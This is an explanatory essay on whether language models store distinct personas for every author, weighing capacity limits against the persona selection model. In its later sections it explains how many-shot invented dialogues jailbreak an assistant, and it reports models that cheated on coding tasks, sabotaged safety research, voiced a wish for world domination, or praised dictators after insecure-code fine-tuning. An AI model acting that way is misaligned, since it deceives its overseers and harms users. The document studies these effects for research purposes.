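# Can language models store a distinct persona for every author in their training data?

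## What storing an author's persona would mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers give it an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust the program until it is good at estimating what comes next in a text. The program handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). For any sequence of n tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that could follow. To generate text, the system draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

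A language model contains two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Parameters are set during training and then stay fixed, whatever text the model processes. Large models have billions of them. The model computes activations from its parameters and the text it is processing, so activations differ from one text to another.

Training has two main phases. Pre-training uses only the prediction task and produces a base model. A base model may well follow a question with three more questions, since many web pages do. Post-training then adjusts the parameters further, using dialogues between a user and a character, so that the character's replies become helpful and accurate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this character the Assistant. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude go through both phases.

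Authors are not an explicit part of the prediction task, but they matter because a writer's identity affects which word comes next. Suppose half the reviewers in a collection of boot reviews are angry and half are pleased, and that at some point the next word is "refund" with probability 0.20 if the reviewer is angry and 0.01 if the reviewer is pleased. A model that cannot tell the two apart does best to give "refund" the average, 0.105. If the review opened with "Third pair from this company, and the sole came off in a week", a model that detects the anger can raise that probability to nearly 0.20. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so when the next word is "refund", the penalty falls from 3.25 bits to about 2.32. Similar reductions are possible wherever a word depends on the writer's mood, age, trade or dialect. Training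 therefore favours parameters that help the model infer facts about the writer.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a small model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of the 4,096 numbers in the model's internal state tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that number at its highest or lowest value, the model generated correspondingly favourable or hostile reviews. The number tracks a single trait that millions of reviewers share, which is far from a full description of any one of them.

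### The idea that models simulate authors

Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, generalises from cases like this. He claims that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced the text, and that these properties then shape the continuation. He demonstrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and some believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, every article by a single author, and trained a small model on them without author labels. A simple classifier that read the model's activations partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing. When he started the model from the average activations of A-type articles, it produced A-type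 statements 89% of the time.

Andreas describes the classifier as recovering "author identity", but the encyclopedia has only types of author, not individuals. The type A articles could come from one author or three thousand, and the training data would be the same. The experiment shows that a model can infer an author's type without a label, but it cannot show that a model distinguishes between authors of the same type.

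*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the simulator, a model's learned rule for continuing text, from the simulacra, the people and things it simulates when given a prompt. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which determine how any arrangement of planets will move. In the limit of ever better prediction, janus argues, one could generate an interactive version of anyone recorded in the training data, and also of people who merely could have appeared there. janus rejects the picture of a model as a set of digital clones and prefers "a compression of the universe into a generative rule". If that is right, a model has no separate store of authors that could fill up. But the essay is mostly about the limit of ever better prediction, and a real model has a fixed number of parameters.

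Shanahan and colleagues use the more cautious term "role play". On their account, a dialogue system maintains a distribution over characters consistent with the text so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to twenty questions. If a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer, the model will name something that fits its replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which suggests that it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the characters are explicitly represented inside the model.

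Describing a model's behaviour as role play or simulation doesn't show whether the model stores a distinct persona for each author, because quite different internal arrangements could produce the same behaviour.

### Authors, personas and traits

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the meaning of "persona" is vague, and define it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the same person is responding to two situations. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) instead uses the word for a consistent set of tendencies across a model's responses, such as agreeing with the user or showing empathy, that isn't tied to a particular author. The choice of definition matters because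 a model with billions of parameters probably has room for a few hundred sets of tendencies, but the first definition would require it to store a persona for every speaker.

An author is whoever or whatever produced a text in the training data. The question of storage requires the fuller notion of a persona, which is the model's internal representation of a text's producer, or of a character in the text, including their traits, knowledge, style and values. A trait is a characteristic, such as formality or honesty, that many authors share and that varies between personas.

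Authors and personas need not match one to one. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent Linda's aims, David's aims and those of the story's implied author, so one writer has given rise to three personas. A Wikipedia article has many editors but a single even voice that belongs to none of them. An automated weather report has no human author. Andreas notes that training collections contain text from automated processes without intentions, and janus adds that some predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, have little to do with any agent. The number of people who wrote the training data is therefore only a rough guide to how many personas a model would need.

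### Three meanings of "having a persona"

The claim that a model has a persona for an author can mean at least three things. Consider, as a hypothetical example, a blogger called Ines Valcourt, a retired piano tuner who has written three hundred posts about her trade. She writes "whilst", distrusts digital pianos and once lost a tuning fork inside a harmonium in Ghent.

A model might store information about Valcourt in particular, such as the fork in Ghent, that it could not infer from general knowledge about piano tuners. Storing information specific to one training example or one author is memorisation. This information takes up space in the model's parameters even if no one ever asks about her.

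A model might instead infer her traits from the text at hand. If someone pastes in the first half of a post with the name removed, the spelling, technical vocabulary and grumbling lead the model to represent an experienced craftsperson with strong opinions in its activations, and its continuation fits that description. This can work even if Valcourt started her blog a year after the model's training ended, because the training data contain other tuners, other grumblers and other people who write "whilst". So the model can infer a persona for Valcourt without storing any record of her, and it can use the same parameters to infer another blogger's persona just as well.

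The remaining possibility is that a model can write as Valcourt when given only her name. This requires a record of her and a link from her name to that record. A model without them would still produce something, perhaps a decent tuner's blog if the prompt mentioned pianos. A reader who did not know her might accept it as hers, but the fork would be missing or in the wrong instrument.

If a model imitates a writer convincingly after reading five samples, that is evidence that it can infer a persona from the samples, but very little evidence that it stored that writer's persona during training.

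In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) combined stored records of individual people with a way to infer personality from writing, leaving the underlying language model's parameters unchanged. Each person in their training set has a latent, a list of numbers fitted to that person's writing, which steers the model's output. A second network, the encoder, learns to predict these latents from writing, so it can produce one for a new person in a single pass. They tested the system on 360 people outside the training set by reading personality from the conditioned model's answers to interview questions. On the axes of the Myers–Briggs personality test, it scored 0.782 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The collection of fitted latents grows with every person added, while one encoder serves any number of people. Since both are additions to the model, they do not show how an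 ordinary model uses its own parameters, and Myers–Briggs categories cover only a small part of anyone's persona. Still, the encoder can evidently infer some of a person's personality from their writing without a stored entry for that person.

Inference usually recovers a range of people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that a short list of traits leaves an individual massively underspecified. Two runs from the same description can produce speakers who disagree about everything the description left out. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because the description fits both speakers. A long life story in the prompt can narrow this range to approximately one person, but then the prompt supplies the details, so the parameters need not contain them.

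### Documents without names

Kang and colleagues also give the idea a compact mathematical form. Let c be a conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the state of the speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The formula averages what each possible speaker z would write next, weighted by how probable that speaker is given the conversation c. The training data contain many pairs of a conversation c and its continuation u, but not z.

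Most web text carries no reliable author label. Bylines can be lost when software extracts a page's text, and people can share usernames or use several. The documents are also short and very numerous. Minder and colleagues trained on about 500 million of them, containing 500 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 tokens each. Valcourt's three hundred posts would be scattered through such a collection. Unless her name or a rare habit of phrase connects them, a model often has no way to link two of them to the same author, and storing them together would do little to improve its predictions. It could even memorise one post word for word without storing any record of Valcourt.

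Author labels seem to help where they exist. Andreas cites earlier models whose developers supplied the author's identity as an input, and the output of those models was easier to control. Ordinary pre-training mostly lacks these labels.

The question is whether the parameters of a base model can hold a separate record for every author in its training data, one that distinguishes that author from others with the same general traits. It concerns base models because post-training, as Kang and colleagues describe it, pushes a model towards a single consistent voice. The capacity argument is that they cannot, because parameters can hold only a limited number of bits of information about the training data and there are too many authors. According to the selection account, which Marks and colleagues develop as the persona selection model, a base model has learned a distribution over personas, and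 context or further training selects one that it could already simulate. According to the generalisation account, a model learns the traits that authors share and combines them, sometimes into a mix that no author in the training data had.

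## The argument that there are too many authors to store

Put as strongly as possible, the capacity argument runs like this:

1. Each parameter of a base model can hold at most c bits of information about the training data, so a model with P parameters has a capacity of c × P bits.
2. N authors wrote the training data, and N is very large.
3. A persona that captures one author, as distinct from others with the same general traits, takes at least b bits that the model cannot work out from anything else it has stored.
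4. N × b is greater than c × P.
5. Therefore the model cannot store a separate persona for every author.

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If there are more possible collections of author records than states, at least two different collections would leave the model with identical parameters, and no prompt could reveal which one it had learned. A better training method would not change this. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether the possible collections do outnumber the states.

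Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, applies the same reasoning to facts instead of authors. Some facts, such as the year a club began, can't be worked out from anything else, so a model that recalls them must store them in its parameters. Li divides the number of bits in those facts by the number of bits one parameter can hold, which gives a minimum size for the model. Li's method can roughly estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret.

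### Possible personas, actual authors and bits per author

Counting all the personas that could exist makes the capacity argument sound stronger than it is. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 240 traits, such as methodical, flippant and bitter, to study the personas of three models. If an author were rated on each of these traits using a four-point scale, there would be 4²⁴⁰ possible sets of ratings, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴, and no physical device could store them all.

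A model needs to store only the personas of the authors in its training data, not every possible persona. If a persona consists of 240 ratings on a four-point scale, each rating takes two bits, so each author takes 480 bits and N authors take 480 × N. Storage per author grows with the logarithm of the number of possible personas, so doubling that number adds only one bit to each author's record.

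An experiment with invented people shows how much the two quantities can differ. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; a different Li) generated people with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a working city, and trained models on their biographies. The lists they drew from allow about 212 trillion different biographies. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the design, each biography holds only about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. Twenty million people, the most that Allen-Zhu and Li tried, therefore come to less than a billion bits.

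Making personas merely distinct takes even less storage. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, 30 bits are enough to give each of a billion authors a different record, and 30 well-chosen yes-or-no traits would do it in principle. Detail takes many more bits. A detailed record of Ines Valcourt, the imaginary piano tuner, would have to include everything she knows about pianos, everyone she has worked for and every opinion she has aired in three hundred posts. Li estimates that a founding year takes about nine bits, even for a model that has already learned the range of plausible years. A record of 100,000 bits would have room for about 11,000 items of that size, which seems a fair allowance for a person's knowledge and opinions, though there is no firm basis for the exact figure.

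So b might be 30, 480 or 100,000, depending on what "a persona for every author" means. Whether the capacity argument succeeds can depend on which value is used.

### How much text, and how many authors

Developers usually give the size of a training set in tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the typical range at 200 billion to 20 trillion. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives about 12.5 trillion tokens, and another, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives about 15.1 trillion for a model with 375 billion parameters. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open collection of web text, has 24 trillion.

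Much of this material comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* says it holds over 300 billion web pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate that humans have written about 400 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and the K2-Horizon training set is about 4% of that. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2022) forecast that training sets would match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. As training sets approach that limit, N approaches the number of people who have ever written anything in public.

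The number of documents in a training set gives a very loose upper limit on the number of authors. The open web part of *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, contains 96.2 million documents that average about 760 tokens. If K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens came entirely from web documents of that length, they would make up nearly 20 billion documents, more than twice the number of people alive. Real training sets also contain books, code and repeated text, and a forum page has several authors, so this figure only indicates the scale.

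In an article quoted in The Rumpus' *universal authorship* (2009), Denis Pelli and Charles Bigelow found that the number of people publishing a book in a given year had grown nearly tenfold every century for six centuries, reaching a million by 2000. Including new media, they estimated that 0.1% of the world's population, or roughly seven million people, were authors in 2009. The Scholarly Kitchen's *the writing revolution begets a social revolution* (2009) reported their projection that this share would grow tenfold each year, so that everyone would be an author by about 2012.

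The projection was a straight extrapolation and deserves little weight. The definition of an author behind the 0.1% figure is a bigger problem here. OUPblog explained that it covered only people whose text reached at least 100 readers, which excluded many bloggers and Twitter users. Training sets can include text that fewer people have read.

N for a large training set is therefore probably between tens of millions and several billion. A billion is a convenient assumption, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

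If a billion people wrote 15.1 trillion tokens, they would average 15,100 tokens each, or about twenty web documents. But some people write far more than others. Li notes that knowledge on the web follows Zipf's law, under which the item at rank k appears about 1/k times as often as the most common item. If authors followed the same curve, which they might not, the million most prolific would account for about two thirds of the text, and half of all authors would have written fewer than about 1,400 tokens, or a couple of short posts. The curve can't be right for the most prolific authors, because the thousandth would have written some 700 million tokens, more than anyone could write in a lifetime. It is more believable for the least prolific, since plenty of people have left a few comments and nothing else.

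### How researchers measure capacity

A parameter typically occupies 16 or 32 bits of computer memory. It cannot hold more information than that, but training may use much less. To measure how much training uses, researchers need training data that has no patterns to learn and contains an exactly known amount of information.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, and they drew every token at random from a set of 2,048. Identifying one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits. Nothing about one token helps to predict another, so a model can beat chance on a string only if it has memorised something about that string. For n strings, the measure is

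memorised bits = 704n − (the model's total penalty on the n strings, in bits)

where the penalty is the same one that training reduces. An untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/2,048 and pays 11 bits for it. If training raises that probability to 1/2, the penalty falls to one bit, and the model has memorised ten bits about that token.

Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on different-sized sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off, and the researchers took this limit as the model's capacity. For one model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings.

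Across all the models, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their overall figure. Doubling the bits per parameter raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits weren't used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because training doesn't always find the best parameters. They also come from models thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.

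Allen-Zhu and Li had found a lower number a year earlier using invented biographies. They described each person in varied sentences and then measured how many bits of fact a model had learned. Their models reached about two bits per parameter across model sizes and several architectures. Two bits is probably the better guide to storing authors, because a persona that the model couldn't use would hardly count as one. The random-string experiments count anything that makes a string more predictable, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li were interested in knowledge that a model can use, for instance to answer a question about someone's birthday.

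The two-bit figure depends heavily on how the model is trained. It requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training, in whatever wording. With 100 appearances, capacity falls to one bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with useless text in a ratio of one to seven, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced that factor to two.

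Measurements from 2026 are mostly near two bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The original model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper treats the result as a lower bound because training was short. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter when they trained two-layer models to attach random labels to short inputs.

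Li's evidence comes from 93 released models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of obscure facts that a model got right rose steadily with the logarithm of its parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. So there is little sign that better designs are raising the number of facts a parameter can hold.

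One recent result seems to undermine this calculation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts and tuned the training much more carefully than earlier researchers had. They found that the width a model needed to learn every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. (Width is the length of the list of numbers a model uses to represent each token.) If storage grew that slowly for authors, a model would not need to be very wide to store a billion of them.

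But their count leaves out the embedding table, the part of a model that holds one row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. In the largest experiment, it held 99% of all the parameters. The 49,920 facts in that experiment contain about 700,000 bits, and only 4,617 parameters lay outside the table. Those parameters would have had to hold about 150 bits each to store the facts without the table, so the table must have held most of the information. When they count every parameter, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter in their six largest experiments, close to the older figure. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary, with no row set aside for Ines Valcourt, and they say they did not test whether their logarithmic rule holds when the table has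 a fixed size.

They also found that models needed less width when the facts obeyed rules, for instance when every sibling relation held in both directions. A model doesn't need to store a fact separately if it can derive it from another, so the capacity argument has to define b as the information about an author that the model cannot derive.

### When the data exceed capacity

If the capacity argument is right, a model can't store a distinct persona for every author. It might store as many as it can and ignore the rest, or it might use its parameters for something else. Morris and colleagues have some evidence on this from a second set of experiments, which used real web text instead of random strings.

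Real text has patterns, so a model can predict a passage well without having memorised it. To separate memorisation from knowledge of general patterns, the researchers compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the smaller model predicted it better than the reference model did.

When the training set was small enough to fit within the models' capacity, the models memorised it and predicted unseen text poorly. Their predictions got worse as the data approached capacity. Once the data exceeded capacity, the models memorised individual passages less, and their predictions for unseen text improved quickly. One theory that Morris and colleagues mention is that once a model can no longer store each passage separately, it has to share information between passages, and this shared information also helps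 it predict unseen text.

They then gave models the opening of a passage and checked whether they produced the exact continuation. With the largest training sets, models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen. The models were apparently predicting the continuations from general patterns rather than recalling them.

This result describes the average passage, and Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, so it is weak evidence about an author whose work appears in thousands of copies. A model can also start to generalise before it runs out of capacity. Song and Ye trained small models on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Some of the models had ample room to memorise every answer but learned the rule straight away instead. Their explanation is that learning the rule was quicker. So a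 model with enough capacity for a billion author records might still never store them.

### A storage budget

We can compare the number of authors with the size of a real model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported its publication in July 2026. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for any one token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion used per token.

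Total parameter count is the right figure for storage. In Li's data, it was a better predictor than active parameter count of how many facts a mixture-of-experts model stored. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that a model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity, although it used under 9% of its parameters at a time.

Kimi K3 could hold 5.6 trillion bits at two bits per parameter, or about 10 trillion at 3.6. If the model stored nothing else and its capacity were divided equally among a billion authors, each would get between 5,600 and 10,000 bits, roughly the size of a long paragraph of plain text. In the illustrative budget that follows, only the bits per parameter and the size of Kimi K3 come from sources, and the number of authors and the sizes of the records are assumptions.

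| Record for each author | Authors | Total bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits | Parameters at 2 bits | Compared with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits (enough to tell authors apart) | 1 billion | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billion | 15 billion | under 1% |
| 480 bits (240 traits, 2 bits each) | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 133 billion | 240 billion | 5–9% |
| 100,000 bits (with knowledge and opinions) | 1 billion | 10¹⁴ | 28 trillion | 50 trillion | 10–18 times its size |
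| 100,000 bits (with knowledge and opinions) | 1 million | 10¹¹ | 28 billion | 50 billion | 1–2% |

The capacity argument fails for thin trait sheets in a model the size of Kimi K3, because a billion of them would fit in less than a tenth of it. They would probably take even less space, because 480 bits per sheet assumes that the 240 traits are unrelated. If most methodical people are also calm, a model that has stored how methodical an author is needs less than two bits to store how calm they are. Lu and colleagues found that their 240 traits varied along a fairly small number of dimensions inside the models they studied, which suggests that the traits overlap a lot. However, they measured the models' role play, not real authors.

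Even if a model has room for author records, storing them may not be a sensible use of that space. Li divides a model's parameters by function into those for facts, those for skills such as reasoning and those for language itself, and author records would compete with all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A billion trait sheets would take at least 34 times as much. The smaller version of the language model DeepSeek-V4 has 284 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the sheets would fill between 47% and 85% of it.

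The conditions of training are a more serious obstacle. The budget uses capacities that models reach after ideal training, which for the two-bit rate means about 1,000 encounters with each fact. An author with twenty short documents gives a model perhaps twenty chances to learn that she is sarcastic, and often nothing in the documents shows that the same person wrote them. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a rate of about 0.05 bits per parameter when models encountered each fact 100 times and the training data had seven parts useless text to one part useful. At that rate, the trait sheets would need 9.6 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3 has.

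That rate may be too pessimistic for a large model. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models memorised more efficiently as training progressed. In its 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed only about a fifth as many presentations, and the pattern extended to rarer sequences in larger models. Still, the experiments used artificial sequences, and nobody has shown that a model could build trait sheets from a handful of scattered posts. The capacity argument fails, but this means only that lack of room does not rule the sheets out.

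The argument easily holds for rich records. A billion records of 100,000 bits would need ten Kimi K3s on the generous measure of capacity and eighteen on the stricter one. N is uncertain, but even 100 million authors would fill the model on the generous measure, leaving no room for grammar. Better training would not make a billion rich records fit. Even if every parameter were a 16-bit number that stored a full 16 bits, Kimi K3 would hold about 45 trillion bits, less than half of what those records require.

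In any case, most authors haven't written enough to fill a rich record. Suppose that a good general model with no knowledge of an author needs about three bits to encode each token of her text, which is a reasonable assumption for web writing. Then an average author's 15,100 tokens would give the model about 45,000 bits of new information, even if it memorised every word. A record of 100,000 bits would require more than 33,000 tokens. Anything the model added beyond her text would be inferred from people like her, so it wouldn't be a record of her.

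Rich records for a million authors, however, would take up at most 2% of Kimi K3, and a million could include many novelists, politicians, scientists and bloggers. If authors did follow Zipf's law, about 21 million would have written the 33,000 tokens that a rich record requires, and records for all of them would take up between a fifth and two fifths of the model. Limited capacity therefore doesn't rule out a detailed persona for nearly everyone who has written at length. It remains unclear whether storing one would improve the model's predictions enough for training to produce it.

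## The view that models select a persona from a learned distribution

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the selection account under the name "persona selection model". They credit the idea to Andreas, janus and Shanahan, among others. The account may require the store of personas that the capacity argument is directed against, since a model can't select a persona it doesn't have. Whether it does depends on what the model selects from.

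### The persona selection model

According to Marks and colleagues, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, which derive from real people, fictional characters, and real and invented AI systems. When a base model writes the next reply for the "Assistant" in a dialogue with a user, the distribution covers many possible Assistants, some helpful and some rude or manipulative.

Post-training provides evidence about which character the Assistant is. Training on an input x and a reply y raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift the Assistant's character further. Marks and colleagues think that this character's traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves, and they recommend predicting its behavior by asking what the Assistant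 would do.

This view would explain why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues take such remarks as a sign that the model draws on human personas when it simulates the Assistant.

In a shorter summary, Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas", rather than merely selecting a finished character. The Assistant can also acquire new skills. For example, no persona in the pre-training data knew Anthropic's own syntax for calling external tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training. On their account, the model learns that the Assistant is someone who knows this syntax.

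### Predictions as a weighted average

The formula behind the account is the one that Kang and colleagues use for speakers in a conversation, with training added. Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation, z a persona and D everything the model has trained on. Then

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x, D)

where the sum runs over all personas z. The weight p(z | x, D) now depends on the training as well as the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(x | z) × p(z | D), so a persona gains weight if it would have been likely to produce the text so far.

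Context alone can greatly change these weights without changing the model's parameters. Some users get an AI assistant to answer harmful requests by filling the prompt with invented dialogues in which it has already answered many of them. Marks and colleagues explain that these dialogues are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training has left a probability of one in a million for an Assistant with no limits, and that each invented dialogue is ten times as probable from that character as from the usual one. Six dialogues make the two characters equally probable, and eight raise the probability of the one without limits to 99%.

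The formula reveals very little about the inside of a model. With enough freedom in defining z, one can write almost any predictor as a weighted average of simpler ones, whether or not it computes its predictions that way. *R²A* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting personas to tasks, writes the persona selection model as an integral of the same form, with one factor for selecting a persona and another for acting it out. The paper notes that a model need not implement these factors as separate modules. By the same reasoning, the formula does not require z to range over stored records.

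Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and post-training consists largely of it. The view that Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning" adds to the formula the stricter claim that fine-tuning changes only the weights p(z | D) and leaves how each persona would write unchanged. On this view, the new examples act as evidence about what sort of author is writing, and the model then predicts text using the updated weights.

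Marks and colleagues think this view is somewhat too strong. Under Bayes' rule, a persona with a probability of zero stays at zero, so conditioning could not add a skill that no persona had. They cite experiments with mixed results. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pre-training data, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model has already learned. But when Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles, the models appeared to learn the skill from scratch.

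### A list of personas or shared machinery

The phrase "a distribution over personas" has two readings, and the capacity argument bears on them very differently.

A "learned distribution" could mean a list of personas. Pre-training would add an entry for each persona, and selection would give some entries more weight and others less. An entry for Ines Valcourt, the imaginary piano tuner, would have to exist before any prompt could select it. Because the model's capacity is limited, the list could hold thin entries for a billion authors or detailed entries for a million prolific ones, but not detailed entries for everybody.

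The learned distribution could also be a distribution over settings. The model would have one set of machinery for writing in character, which would take as input a description of the character, such as how formal, honest or old they are and how much they know about a subject. Pre-training would teach the model which descriptions are common and which traits go together. Selecting a persona would mean narrowing the range of descriptions rather than retrieving a stored persona. The model could then produce many personas by combining a small number of settings, without storing each one separately.

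A distribution of personas takes far less storage than a separate persona for every author. Suppose a model stores the average and variance among authors of each of the 240 traits that Lu and colleagues used, along with the correlation between each pair of traits. That makes 240 averages, 240 variances and 28,680 correlations, or 29,160 numbers, which take about 470,000 bits at 16 bits each. If the traits follow a normal distribution, these numbers determine the probability of every combination of trait levels, including combinations that belong to people not yet born. A billion separate trait sheets would take 480 billion bits, about a million times as much.

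Real authors surely don't follow a neat bell curve, so their distribution would take more parameters to describe, and the machinery that turns a description into prose would take far more parameters than the distribution. But neither number has to grow with every author in the training data. The capacity argument multiplies the number of authors by the bits each one requires. Under the shared-machinery reading, the parameters don't store a separate set of bits for each author, because the description of whoever is writing the current text is in the activations. The argument therefore rules out the list reading, at least for detailed entries, but not the shared-machinery reading.

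The mechanisms shared across personas can make the model write like an opinionated piano tuner, but the model still needs a stored record of Valcourt to produce the detail about the tuning fork in Ghent.

Marks and colleagues do not choose between the readings, and their wording partly supports both. They describe the model as "selecting from a bank of personas that it is capable of representing". A bank suggests a list, but a model can be capable of representing a persona without having stored it. They also imagine a model as an operating system with "persona submodules", but do not specify whether each persona has its own submodule or all of them share a few. Elsewhere they call persona simulation a sort of "meta-agency", which training can use for particular goals and beliefs. This fits the shared-machinery reading much better, because a single general ability takes the goals and beliefs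 as inputs.

*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a more definite mechanism. Its fictional base model has "author simulator" circuitry that can simulate arbitrary authors, and additional circuitry that selects which author properties to feed into it. Post-training fixes some of these inputs, so the simulator always receives a description along the lines of a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot from a certain company. This closely matches the shared-machinery reading, with author properties as the settings.

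A commenter on the Anthropic post asked how that picture differed from the persona selection model, and one of the post's authors replied that its early stages matched. So the people who proposed the selection account seem to accept the shared-machinery reading. But neither text reports finding an author simulator inside a real model.

### Insecure code as evidence about the Assistant

The main evidence for the selection account comes from surprising results in fine-tuning experiments. A small calculation shows why these results are less surprising if the account is correct.

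Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to the Assistant being ethical and competent, 9% to its being careless and 1% to its being malicious. Developers then fine-tune the model on an example in which a user asks for ordinary code and the reply contains a security hole that nobody requested. The table gives a made-up probability that each character would write such a reply. The product is this probability times the character's prior probability, and the new probability is the product divided by the total of all three products, 0.0104.

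| The Assistant is | Before | Chance of an unrequested security hole | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethical | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 9% |
| careless | 9% | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 43% |
| malicious | 1% | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 48% |

After one example, the hypothesis that the Assistant is malicious has gone from the least probable to the most probable. A malicious Assistant would also behave badly on questions unrelated to code, so on this account the bad behavior should spread to other topics.

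Suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to show to a class on computer security. An ethical Assistant would write it too. If all three characters would comply with probability 0.9, every prior is multiplied by the same number, so the probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. The same code is therefore evidence of malice only when the user didn't ask for it.

Developers apply this idea in inoculation prompting, where they change the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, and Claude then also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts asked for cheating, Claude no longer expressed this desire.

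Taken literally, though, Bayes' rule would predict a much larger shift than any of the experiments found. After a second independent example with the same probabilities, the malicious hypothesis would have a probability of 92%, and after ten it would be practically certain. Fine-tuning sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of examples.

### What the fine-tuning experiments found

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. They called this emergent misalignment. As Nadaf (2026) summarises in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley's team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes.

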